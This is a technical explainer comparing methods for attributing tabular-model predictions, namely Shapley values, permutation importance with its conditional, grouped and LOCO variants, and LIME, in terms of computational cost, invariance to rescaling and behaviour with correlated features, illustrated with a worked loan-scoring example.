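# Explaining tabular models: what common explainers cost, how rescaled and correlated inputs affect them, and how to choose one

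## What explainers compute, and how to compare their cost and invariance

A tabular model takes one row of a table and predicts a number, such as a price or a risk score. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes each row as an observation and each column as a feature, an attribute of that observation. The columns can hold very different kinds of data, such as a salary in dollars, an age in years or a category like "tenant", whereas every pixel of a photograph is the same kind of quantity. Models for tables range from a weighted sum that fits on one line to ensembles of hundreds of decision trees and large neural networks, and nobody can understand the larger ones just by reading them.

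Explainers exist mainly for those bigger models. An explainer is a procedure that scores each feature of a trained model by its influence on the model's predictions or accuracy. This score is called the feature's attribution. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models*, list debugging and the search for hidden bias among the reasons people want explanations. Two explainers can disagree about the same model and the same row without either being wrong, because "influence" has more than one reasonable meaning. Before choosing an explainer, it helps to know how much computation it needs, which changes to the data leave its scores unchanged, and how it handles correlated features.

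### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the model

f = 0.02 × income − 0.05 × debt

where both amounts are in thousands of dollars and a higher score favours approval. One applicant has an income of 80 and a debt of 10.

| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Mean over all applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Standard deviation (typical spread around the mean) | 20 | 10 |
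| The applicant | 80 | 10 |

The applicant's score is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the average score is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. For a weighted sum, the average prediction equals the prediction for the average row, which is generally not true for a curved function. The explainer must account for the gap of 1.1 between this applicant and the average one. Income and debt are also independent in this example, so the lender can learn nothing about one from the other. Columns in real data are rarely independent.

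In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) use a loan decision to explain that an attribution measures how influential a feature was for a specific applicant. This is a local attribution because it applies to a single row. A global attribution describes a feature's influence over a whole dataset, and the two can differ considerably. For example, another applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 40, which gives a score of 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. This applicant's income equals the mean, so debt accounts for the low score, even though income matters a good deal to the lender's decisions in general.

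One way to get a global attribution is to average the absolute values of local attributions over many rows. Using absolute values prevents rows where income helped from cancelling rows where it hurt. Another way is to measure directly how much the model's accuracy falls when a feature stops being informative. Unlike averaging local attributions, this requires the true outcomes, such as who repaid.

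### Counting the cost

Most explainers compare the prediction made with a feature's real value to the prediction made without it. A model that expects a value for every feature can't run with one missing, so the explainer has to fill in a replacement. The replacement can come from a single reference row, called the baseline, or from a sample of rows, called the background data. With background data, the explainer averages the model's predictions over the sample, so each average over 100 rows takes 100 predictions.

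This makes the model evaluation, one prediction for one row, a natural unit of computation, and it doesn't depend on hardware. Research papers often use a larger unit that is easy to confuse with it. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) measures its budget in coalitions. A coalition is a subset of the features that keep their real values while the explainer treats the others as absent. The paper's tabular tests average over 50 background rows, so a budget of 1,000 coalitions means 50,000 model evaluations.

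An explainer's total running time is the number of evaluations multiplied by the time per evaluation, plus the time the explainer spends on its own arithmetic once the predictions are in. Fumagalli and colleagues simulate times from 0.001 to 1 second per coalition, and they note that evaluating a coalition can require anything from a plain prediction to estimating the distribution of the missing features or retraining the whole model. Money can be a tighter limit than time. *ShaplEIG* (2026) notes that providers may charge for each call to a large foundation model, and it compares estimation methods at equal budgets of at most 512 coalitions.

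Computation outside the model calls usually matters less than the calls themselves. *PolySHAP* (2026) found that running time grew in proportion to the budget and that the computation after the last model call would be negligible in most applications. However, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues propose ends with a regression whose work grows with the cube of the budget, so ten times as many coalitions means about a thousand times as much work in that step. They recommend capping that work for large budgets. The regression would add little to the running time of a slow model, but it could take longer than the predictions of a small tree ensemble that predicts in microseconds.

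Row counts alone do not determine an explainer's running time either. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one sampling-based explainer always explained 50 rows using 150 background rows, but it took 3.5 seconds on one dataset and 4,016 seconds (more than an hour) on another.

Explainers also differ in how much access to the model they need. Bodria and colleagues distinguish model-agnostic explainers, which work on any model, from model-specific ones, which work on only one type. A model-agnostic explainer typically needs only predictions, so an outsider who can query the model can run it. A model-specific one may need a network's weights or every tree's split rules, but it can take far less computation. For linear models, decision trees and some other models, researchers have found exact algorithms that use the model's known structure and avoid sampling. An auditor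 can't use these algorithms if the model's owner refuses access to that structure.

We compare explainers on one standard job, explaining 1,000 rows of a table with 20 features using 100 background rows. Predicting those 1,000 rows takes 1,000 model evaluations. Averaging over the background rows for a single coalition of features per explained row takes 100,000 evaluations, which is under two minutes at a millisecond each and more than a day at a second each.

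### Three questions behind the word "invariance"

People who call an explanation invariant to scaling may mean that it stays the same when the same function is rewritten for new units, when the model is retrained on rescaled data, or when the model's output is rescaled. If the explanation changes, the explainer can be the cause in one of these cases but not in another.

Start with new units. Suppose a model predicts electricity demand from temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, as 0.1 × temperature. Someone moves the data to Celsius and rewrites the model as 0.18 × temperature + 3.2, so that it gives the same prediction for every day. A day at 68 °F is a day at 20 °C, and both versions predict 6.8. The weight has gone from 0.1 to 0.18, but the function from weather to demand has not changed, and it would be odd if temperature became more important because of a switch of thermometer. Sundararajan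 and Najmi call the corresponding requirement affine scale invariance: a feature's units and zero point should not determine its attribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, write it as

A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F ∘ T⁻¹), where T(x) = (x₁, …, c·xᵢ + d, …, xₙ) and c ≠ 0.

Here A is the explainer, x the row to explain, x′ the baseline and F the model. T converts feature i to its new units and leaves the other features unchanged. F ∘ T⁻¹ is the rewritten model, which undoes the conversion and then applies F. For a conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius, c is 5/9 and d is −160/9. The equation requires the attributions in the old units, on the left, to equal those in the new units, on the right.

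The baseline and every background row must be converted too, which is easy to miss. If the reference day was 50 °F, it must become 10 °C. An analyst who leaves the number 50 in the code after the switch compares every day with a day at 50 °C, and the attributions change for that reason alone. The property covers only multiplication by a constant and a shift of the zero point. It does not cover taking logarithms, sorting incomes into bands, or splitting one category column into several yes/no columns.

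Retraining a model on rescaled inputs may produce a different function. If it does, the attributions can legitimately differ too, and the difference is not a flaw in the explainer. How much the function changes depends on the kind of model. Pinheiro, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, tested 14 learning algorithms on 16 datasets, with 12 scaling methods and with no scaling. The starkest case was a dataset of beans to be sorted into seven classes from 16 measurements. A multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, classified 29.8% of the test rows correctly when trained on raw columns. After standardization, which subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, it reached 93.3%. A random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, scored 92.4% on raw columns and 92.3% after standardization. The perceptron didn't always gain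 this much from standardization, and on a small glass-identification dataset it did slightly worse. The study also left every algorithm at its default settings, and tuning might have improved the perceptron's accuracy on the raw bean data.

Tree-based models split on thresholds, such as whether income exceeds 60, so only the order of the values determines which rows fall on each side. *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation* (2026) repeats the standard statement that these models are invariant to monotonic transformations, which preserve or reverse that order. This is right for rows in the training data, but *Splitting matters* (Galili and Meilijson, 2016) supplies a small qualification for new rows. Many programs put the threshold halfway between the two nearest training values. If the training values are 1, 2 and 10, and the class changes between 2 and 10, the threshold is 6. If the column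 is squared first, the threshold is 52, which corresponds to about 7.2 on the original scale. A new row with the value 7 is therefore above the threshold in the first tree and below it in the second.

The discrepancy shrinks as more data fall near the split. In the idealized case that Galili and Meilijson analyse, a midpoint threshold misclassifies about 4% of new rows when it is based on 10 observations and about 0.4% when it is based on 100. A change of units does not cause the problem, since the midpoint of two incomes in dollars is 1,000 times their midpoint in thousands of dollars. Ordinary decision trees therefore stay essentially the same under increasing transformations, with exceptions close to the thresholds.

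Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that take the training rows as context and predict on a new table without further training. *RoFE* (Qiao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that the predictions of one such model, TabICL, do not change when someone adds a constant to a column or multiplies it by a positive constant, provided the labelled rows and the new rows get the same treatment. This is because TabICL standardizes each column first, so the units never reach the network. *TabFM* (2026) describes another such model whose network is sensitive to numerical scaling and even to the order of the columns. Because models of this type differ, an analyst has to check the preprocessing of each one to know whether rescaling matters.

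An attribution also depends on which model output is being explained. Many classifiers compute log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and then convert them to a probability p. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) notes that either quantity can be explained for a logistic regression. The log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, which makes attribution easy, but the probability is a nonlinear function of that sum. If the lender's score is a log-odds, going from the average score of 0 to the applicant's 1.1 raises the probability by 25 percentage points, from 0.50 to 0.75. Adding another 1.1 would raise it by only 15 points, to 0.90.

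Multiplying the output by a constant does not change the feature ranking for explainers that are linear in the model. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that doubling the outputs doubles the attributions. Moving from log-odds to probability, however, can change the ranking. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that one model's most important features are ordered differently on the two scales, and explains the difference by the nonlinear conversion between them. Both orders are valid, so readers need to know the output scale to interpret the attributions.

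### When columns carry the same information

Replacing one value in a row while leaving the rest unchanged is safe only if the columns are unrelated. Otherwise it can produce rows that never occur. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) mentions retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born. The model still returns a prediction for such a row, but it is an extrapolation that the training data did not constrain.

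A variant of the loan example shows how bad this can get. Add a third column, "income copy", which equals income in every row, and leave the model as it was, so that the copy has a weight of zero. The applicant's row is now income 80, copy 80, debt 10. Compare the lender's model with this one:

g = 1.02 × income − 1.00 × income copy − 0.05 × debt.

g and f give the same score on every row that can exist, because the extra 1.00 × income and the −1.00 × copy cancel, so no test on real applicants could distinguish them. If the copy is replaced with its average of 50 while income stays at 80, the original model still returns 1.1, but the rival returns 81.6 − 50 − 0.5 = 31.1. An explainer that evaluates such rows measures a real property of the formula, but one with no bearing on any applicant the lender will meet.

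Replacing a feature's values only with plausible ones avoids unrealistic rows, but it can also lower the measured importance of correlated features. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) considers two highly correlated features and shuffles one of them only among rows where the other is nearly the same. This largely removes the extrapolation, but it also removes much of the shuffled feature's measured importance, because the other feature already largely determines its value and the shuffling barely changes it.

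More data cannot settle how to credit information that two columns share. In the loan variant, one can give all the credit to income, the column with the weight. One can split it evenly, because both columns carry the same facts about the applicant. Or one can give neither column any, because deleting either would lose nothing as long as the other stayed. Sundararajan and Najmi object to crediting columns that the model does not use. Their example is a fairness check on a feature that must play no role in the model and plays none. A non-zero attribution would lead the checker to believe that the model was sensitive to that feature. This objection is strong when the goal is to explain what the formula does, but weaker when the goal is to learn what the data reveal about the applicant. A lender who has removed a sensitive column but kept a close stand-in for it may well want to learn the latter.

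### The Shapley value and the choice it leaves open

Several of the most widely used explainers borrow their rule for sharing credit from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s. The setting was a group of players who earn something together and want to divide it. In a tabular model the players are the features. Write N for the set of all n features, S for a coalition, and v(S) for the model's output when only the features in S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

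φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the coalition S. The first is a weight, equal to the fraction of all possible feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in output when i is added, over all the orders in which features can be added one at a time.

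Two features, A and B, can be added in only two orders. Suppose the output is 0 with neither present, 4 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 10 with both. If A goes first, it adds 4 and B then adds 6. If B goes first, it adds 2 and A then adds 8. A's Shapley value is the average of 4 and 8, which is 6, and B's is the average of 6 and 2, which is 4. They sum to 10, the total change in output from adding both features. Together the features add 4 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and averaging over the orders splits that surplus equally.

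The argument for this rule over others is a uniqueness theorem, restated by Fumagalli and colleagues, that only the Shapley value satisfies four conditions at once. The attributions add up to the total change in output. Features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares. A feature that never changes v gets zero. If v is a weighted sum of two other such functions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Units enter the formula only through v, so a unit conversion that doesn't change v doesn't change the Shapley values.

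The theorem assumes that the value function v is given, but a trained model does not come with one. The analyst has to supply a rule for what the model outputs when some features are absent. The rule can take the absent values from a baseline, or average over background data, either regardless of the features that are present or restricted to values plausible alongside them. Another option is to retrain the model on the columns in S alone. Sundararajan and Najmi show that these choices lead to very different attributions, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That is a little harsh, since the theorem does determine how to divide the credit once v is fixed. But it does not determine v, and the choice of v decides how correlated columns are treated.

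Applying the formula as written also takes a lot of computation. Twenty features form 2²⁰ coalitions, a little over a million. The standard job, with 100 background rows per coalition and 1,000 rows to explain, would need about 105 billion model evaluations, which would take more than three years at a millisecond each.

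## Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts once a column no longer carries any information about the outcome. It works on one column at a time, so it avoids the million coalitions of the Shapley formula.

### The procedure and its cost

The analyst needs a fitted model, rows with known outcomes, and a loss, which is a number that grows as predictions get worse. For numerical outcomes the loss is often the squared error. For classes it can be the share of rows the model gets wrong. The steps are:

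1. Predict every row and compute the average loss.
2. Shuffle one column's values among the rows, leaving the other columns and the outcomes in place.
3. Predict every row again. The increase in average loss is the column's score for this shuffle.
4. Restore the column, repeat with fresh shuffles, and average the increases.
5. Do the same for every other column.

Shuffling a column keeps its mean and spread but breaks its link to the outcome, as intended. It also breaks the column's links to all the other columns. Most criticism of the method concerns this second effect, which can produce impossible rows, such as one describing a retired child.

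Breiman introduced permutation importance in *Random Forests* (2001) as a way to interpret random forests. Each tree trains on a random sample of the rows, and the rows left out are called "out of bag" for that tree. Breiman shuffled a column's values among those rows, ran the rows down the tree, and reported how much the forest's error rate rose. This required no separate test set. In one example, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled the error, and a forest trained on that issue alone misclassified 4.3% of test rows, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

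In a diabetes dataset, variable 2 had the highest permutation importance and variable 8 the second highest. A forest using variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked variable 6 reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. A forest that has both variables uses both, so shuffling either one raises the error, even if a forest trained without one of them would be about as accurate.

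Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the procedure to any model by shuffling the inputs to the whole model instead of to each tree. Their measure, model reliance, is the loss after shuffling divided by the loss before. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the column, and a value of 2 means shuffling the column doubles the loss. They note that most of their results also hold for the difference instead of the ratio.

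They also replaced Breiman's single random shuffle with an average over all pairs of different rows, so the result no longer depends on a random shuffle. With 1,000 rows, this takes 999,000 evaluations per column. Their faster alternative splits the data into two halves and swaps the column's values between them, which takes only 1,000 evaluations.

With ordinary repeated shuffles, the number of model evaluations is

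(1 + repeats × features) × rows,

where the 1 stands for the first pass over the intact data. *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* gives five repeats as the default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The standard job then takes (1 + 5 × 20) × 1,000 = 101,000 evaluations. That is about as many as it takes to average over the background rows for just one coalition per explained row. Permutation importance needs no background rows, because the shuffled column supplies its own replacement values.

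Permutation importance gives the analyst one global ranking of the 20 columns. It doesn't explain the prediction for any single row, so the analyst can't use it to tell a rejected applicant what counted against them.

### Recoding a column, and changing the loss

Suppose the lender stores the logarithm of income instead of income, and changes the model to convert it back to income before using it. Shuffling the logarithms in a given order puts the same incomes in the same rows as shuffling the incomes in that order. Each shuffled row gets the same prediction from both models, so the loss rises by the same amount.

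The argument holds for any one-to-one recoding, in which different old values always get different new values, and not just for affine rescaling. Examples include new units, logarithms of positive numbers and new labels for categories. The argument does not cover sorting incomes into bands, because different incomes get the same code and the analyst cannot rewrite the model exactly to take bands as input. Splitting a category column into several yes/no columns is a borderline case. If the analyst shuffles the new columns separately, some rows will belong to two categories at once or to none. Shuffling them as a block gives the original score.

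The size of the scores depends on the loss and on the scale of the output. If a model predicts house prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, every squared-error score grows by a factor of a million, but the ranking and Fisher and colleagues' ratio do not change. Switching to a different loss can change the ranking. A column that moves predicted probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9 never changes which side of 0.5 a row falls on, so it scores zero if the loss counts misclassified rows, but it can score well under a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.

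### Scores for the loan model

For a weighted sum and squared error, the score has a simple formula. Let w be a column's weight, x its value in some row, x′ the value that the shuffle puts there, and e the model's original error on that row. Shuffling changes the error to e + w(x − x′), and the squared error becomes

e² + 2ew(x − x′) + w²(x − x′)².

The first term is the original loss. The middle term averages to zero if the errors are uncorrelated with the feature. In the last term, the average squared difference between two values drawn at random from the same column is twice the column's variance. So the score is

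2 × weight² × variance.

In the loan example, the permutation importance of income is 2 × 0.02² × 20² = 0.32 and that of debt is 2 × 0.05² × 10² = 0.50. Expressing income in dollars would divide its weight by 1,000 and multiply its standard deviation by 1,000, so its importance would still be 0.32. Debt ranks first across all applicants, but for the applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 10, income contributes 0.6 to the score and debt contributes 0.5.

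The interpretability-tax article notes that when a model predicts a number, scikit-learn measures the drop in R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. This drop is the squared-error score divided by the variance of the outcome. If the loan model predicted perfectly, that variance would be 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, and the drops would be 0.78 for income and 1.22 for debt. The drop for debt exceeds 1 because the model with shuffled debts does worse than predicting the average for everyone.

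Now bring back the column "income copy", which equals income in every row. The three models below give every real applicant the same score.

| Model | Income shuffled | Copy shuffled | Both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 × income − 0.05 × debt | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 × income + 0.01 × copy − 0.05 × debt | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 1.02 × income − 1.00 × copy − 0.05 × debt | 832.32 | 800 | 0.32 |

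When the model splits the weight equally between the two columns, each gets a quarter of the original score, because the formula squares the halved weight. A reader could conclude from that ranking that income hardly matters. The third model's scores are too high, reaching the hundreds even though the columns' joint effect is the same as before. Correlation can lower or raise the scores, depending on how the fitted model uses the columns. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites a prostate cancer study in which scores were too low because different combinations of genes could give the same prediction.

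### Experiments with correlated columns

In random forests, permutation importance mostly overstates correlated predictors. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, ran 500 simulations in which the outcome was generated from a weighted sum of twelve predictors. The first four predictors had weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0 and correlations of 0.9 with one another. The next four had weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0 and were independent, as were the last four, which had no influence. Because the weights in the first two groups differ only in sign, a measure that followed the weights would give both groups the same pattern of scores, but plain permutation greatly overstated the importance of the correlated group.

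Strobl and colleagues found two reasons why a useless column can get a positive score when it closely tracks a useful one. First, a tree picks one column at a time to split on, and the useless column can look just as good for the first split, so the forest does use it. Second, shuffling a column can produce a positive score either because the column is related to the outcome or because it is related to the other columns, and only the relation to the outcome is of interest.

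Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, looked at where shuffled rows end up. They simulated ten features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first five had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network on 2,000 rows and averaged the rankings over 50 simulations. With independent features, all three models ranked the features by their weights. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the linear model kept the right order, but the forest and the network ranked those two above the other three features with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2.

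A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ was an irrelevant column with a correlation of 0.9 to x₁. On a plot of the two columns, the data lie along the diagonal and the other two corners are nearly empty. Near the data, the forest's predictions did not depend on x₂, which is correct. In the empty corners, each tree took its prediction from whichever end of the diagonal its last splits happened to reach, so the forest's predictions changed with x₂. Shuffling x₂ moves many rows into those corners and makes the column look important. With neural networks, the problem was instead that predictions in the corners varied widely between networks trained on fresh samples. In tests with up to 5,000 rows, more data removed the bias at low correlations but only reduced it at high ones.

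Real data can produce much larger errors than these simulations. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* examines 506 Boston neighbourhoods with a regression that includes products of pairs of features. Shuffling the zoning column raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values is only about 84. When the shuffle kept the zoning values plausible given the other columns, the score fell to 0.72 and the column dropped from first place. Hooker and colleagues' reassuring result for linear models therefore covers plain weighted sums but not models that multiply features. Scores for a random forest on the same data barely changed, so a flexible model with correlated inputs won't always give misleading scores.

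### Remedies

**Conditional permutation** shuffles a column only among rows that are similar in the other columns. Strobl and colleagues used the forest's own splits to group similar rows. For each tree, they took the cutpoints of the columns correlated with the one being shuffled, used them to divide the whole dataset into a grid, and shuffled only within its cells. In their simulation, the two correlated features with weights of 5 then scored about the same as the independent features with weights of −5. The correlated features with smaller weights still scored too high, but by much less than with ordinary permutation.

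The coarse grid probably explains part of that agreement with the weights. If a shuffle held the other columns exactly fixed and was applied to the true weighted sum, the correlated features would score only about 13% as much as the independent ones. *Trustworthy Feature Importance* computes this kind of benchmark for Hooker and colleagues' ten features. The score of each correlated feature falls from 0.167 when the features are independent to 0.033 when the correlation is 0.9, even though its weight stays the same. Conditional scores measure what a column adds to the others, so an analyst should not read them as estimates of the weights.

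The standard job still takes 101,000 model evaluations, but the analyst also needs to know which values of each column are plausible, which generally means fitting another model per column. *Trustworthy Feature Importance* converts every column to a bell-shaped scale, predicts each column from the rest, shuffles only the prediction errors, and converts back. This provably produces realistic rows if the columns depend on each other as jointly normal variables do, but real tables may not meet that condition. An alternative in the same paper uses knockoffs, synthetic columns that imitate the correlations of the real ones, but it still left the Boston zoning column with a score of 54. *TRIP* (2025) reports that the tree-based scheme works well up to about 500 rows and becomes intractable as datasets grow.

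**Grouped permutation** shuffles related columns as a block, which keeps their values matched. Income and its copy then have a joint score of 0.32 in all three loan models. Fisher and colleagues' definition already allows this, because its "column" can be any set of columns. Grouping 20 features into five blocks also reduces the number of evaluations from 101,000 to 26,000. However, someone has to choose the blocks, the score does not show how much each column in a block contributes, and impossible rows still appear if a block is correlated with columns outside it. Testing all 190 pairs of 20 features for joint importance would take 951,000 evaluations.

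**Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO)** removes a column, retrains the model without it, and compares the losses of the two models. LOCO never creates impossible rows. The standard job needs only 21,000 predictions, but it also needs 20 additional training runs, which usually take far more compute, though the difference is smaller for tabular foundation models. An outside auditor who can only query the model can't use LOCO.

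In the original loan model with independent columns, LOCO gives income 0.16 and debt 0.25, half their permutation scores. With the income copy added, both income columns get zero, because a model refitted without one can use the other. Fisher and colleagues raise the more basic objection that LOCO compares two models, so it measures how much the training algorithm needs a column, not how much either model relies on it.

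Retraining the model after shuffling a feature can change practical conclusions. Hooker and colleagues used a random forest to predict hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under Breiman's measure but low when they shuffled each column and trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Someone selecting features by Breiman's measure could have kept temperature and discarded the year, which ranked higher with retraining.

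Even with retraining, significance tests can produce too many false positives. Hooker and colleagues added noise columns that had a correlation of 0.7 with real features but provided no information beyond those features. A test at the 5% level should flag such columns as important about 5% of the time. With shuffling and retraining, the rate was well above 5% in many settings, especially with many noise columns, and they warn that tests based on dropping columns have the same problem. The rate stayed close to 5% when they replaced the noise columns with knockoffs or with draws from the true conditional distribution. They therefore regard conditioning and retraining together as the best standard, although this combination requires the most computation.

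For analysts who want to keep using plain permutation importance, *TRIP* proposes a statistical test to diagnose when the scores are biased. Repeating the shuffle more times can't replace this test, because it averages out the shuffle's randomness but still moves rows into the same regions without data.

### The case for plain permutation

Whether the inflated scores are errors depends on what the analyst wants to know. Hooker and colleagues want to learn about the process that generated the data, and they distinguish this from a "model audit", which takes the fitted model as given and summarizes its behaviour. Hooker and Mentch (2019) called the permutation methods "flawed" in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, an earlier version of the paper. In the later version, Hooker and colleagues argue more cautiously that the methods can be misleading.

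In an audit, plain permutation can distinguish a column the model uses from an unused copy. In the first loan model, income scores 0.32 and its copy, which has a weight of zero, scores zero. The replacements for plain permutation, LOCO and exact conditional permutation, give both columns zero, so an auditor couldn't tell from either method which one the model uses. If the lender were forbidden to use that column, zero would be the wrong score for it.

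Even the third loan model's importance scores of 832 and 800 indicate a real danger. If the two income columns came from separate databases and one failed, the lender would get impossible rows like those permutation creates, and the model's predictions would become nonsense. Fisher and colleagues write that importance scores can help identify which columns need precise measurement and in which scenarios a model may fail.

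High scores on correlated columns also help in some scientific uses. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* found that unscaled scores were unbiased when no predictor was related to the outcome. When some were, correlated predictors received a larger share of the importance, and the paper concludes that whether this counts as bias depends on the application. In genetics, neighbouring markers are correlated, and a cluster of high scores can help locate the variant responsible. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* similarly calls high scores for such predictors "not outright wrong", though they may surprise users accustomed to regression coefficients.

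The defence applies only to the model the analyst tested. The three loan models fit the data equally well, but their scores for income range from 0.08 to 832. Fisher and colleagues therefore also compute model class reliance, the lowest and highest reliance on a column among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. If even the highest value is low, no good model of that type relies much on the column.

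They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they fitted models that predict its score from public criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They found that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the well-performing models relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does.

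## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. Unlike permutation importance, it explains one prediction at a time. It queries the model on artificial rows, fits a small linear model (the surrogate) to the predictions, and reports the surrogate's coefficients as attributions.

### The procedure and its cost

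With the default settings for tables, the steps are:

1. Cut each numerical column at its quartiles, which gives four bins with about a quarter of the training rows in each.
2. Create artificial rows. For each column, pick a bin at random and draw a value inside it from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.
3. Get the model's prediction for every artificial row.
4. Recode each artificial row as zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever its bin matches that of the row being explained.
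5. Weight each artificial row by its closeness to the row being explained.
6. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the model's output from the zeros and ones, and report the largest coefficients.

In symbols, LIME chooses the coefficients β that minimize

Σᵢ πᵢ × ( f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ )² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²,

where xᵢ is an artificial row, zᵢⱼ its zeros and ones, and πᵢ its weight. The last term is a mild penalty on large coefficients. Kernel SHAP solves a weighted regression of much the same form, with different weights.

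According to its documentation, the LIME library by default uses 5,000 artificial rows and reports at most ten features. The standard job therefore takes 5,000 × 1,000 = 5 million model evaluations, about 50 times as many as permutation importance. This takes 83 minutes if each evaluation takes a millisecond, and 58 days if each takes a second. The number of evaluations does not grow with the number of columns, although a wider table may need more artificial rows to give stable results.

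LIME is less local than its name suggests. In the library's source code, *lime tabular*, the weight of an artificial row is exp(−m / (2 × width²)), where m is the number of columns in which the row and the applicant fall in different bins. The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. A perfect match therefore gets a weight of 1, and a row that differs from the applicant in every column still gets 0.41, however many columns there are.

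### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of artificial rows grows, and they derived a formula for those values. If the kernel is wide and there are p bins per column, the formula reduces to

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) × (average prediction with column j in the applicant's bin − average prediction overall).

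Both averages are over artificial rows. The theorem assumes a bounded model and no penalty term, though the penalty makes almost no difference at the default settings. The sample size the theorem requires for its guarantee is far too pessimistic to use, exceeding 10¹⁸ rows for 20 columns and four bins. But in the paper's experiments with 10 and 20 columns, 5,000 rows gave averages close to the predicted values.

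For a weighted sum, the coefficient is the column's weight times the difference between the average value in the applicant's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. The kernel width drops out. Suppose the artificial incomes average 25, 44, 56 and 75 in the four bins, and the debts 7, 17, 23 and 33, which is roughly what bell-shaped columns would give. The applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 10 is in the top income bin and the bottom debt bin, so the coefficients are

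- income: 0.02 × (75 − 41.7) = 0.67
- debt: −0.05 × (7 − 24.3) = 0.87.

LIME ranks debt first, although income contributes more to the gap between this applicant's score and the average applicant's (0.6 against 0.5). The income is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and the debt is 1, but binning discards that difference because both values fall in an outermost quarter. The coefficients add up to 1.53, while the gap is 1.1. Someone with an income of 65 and the same debt would score 0.8 and get an identical explanation.

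Crossing a bin edge has the opposite effect. An income of 49 is in the second bin and gets a coefficient of −0.16, while an income of 51 is in the third and gets +0.16, even though the two applicants' scores differ by 0.04.

A feature that the model uses gets a coefficient of zero when its average in the applicant's bin equals the mean of its averages in the other bins. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model on ten evenly spread columns. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins, but all ten were close to zero with five, which put the row in the middle bin of every column. This can also happen with quartile bins if a column is skewed. If incomes averaged 10, 20, 35 and 75 in the four bins, everyone in the third bin would get a coefficient of zero for income, however heavily the model weighted it, because 35 is also the mean of 10, 20 and 75.

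Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for any bounded model, features the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. They also found a different kind of false positive. Suppose a tree predicts high values only inside one small box. A row far from the box, where predictions are flat, can still get a large coefficient for a column if its bin in that column lines up with the box. This happens because the closeness measure counts mismatched bins regardless of how far apart they are.

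### Units, bins and the kernel width

Whether LIME depends on units varies with its settings.

| Setting | New units or zero point | Logarithm of a column |
|---|---|---|
| Quartile bins (default) | No change | Same bins, slightly different coefficients |
| Standardized columns | No change | Different coefficients |
| Raw columns | Different coefficients and weights | Different coefficients and weights |

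**With quartile bins**, a change of units moves the bin edges along with the data, so every artificial row keeps the same zeros and ones and the same prediction. Taking logarithms leaves each training row in its bin, but LIME draws values inside the bin from a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, which shifts the averages slightly. Splitting a category column into several yes/no columns has a larger effect. LIME draws the new columns separately, which creates the same impossible rows as shuffling them separately, and the extra columns widen the kernel.

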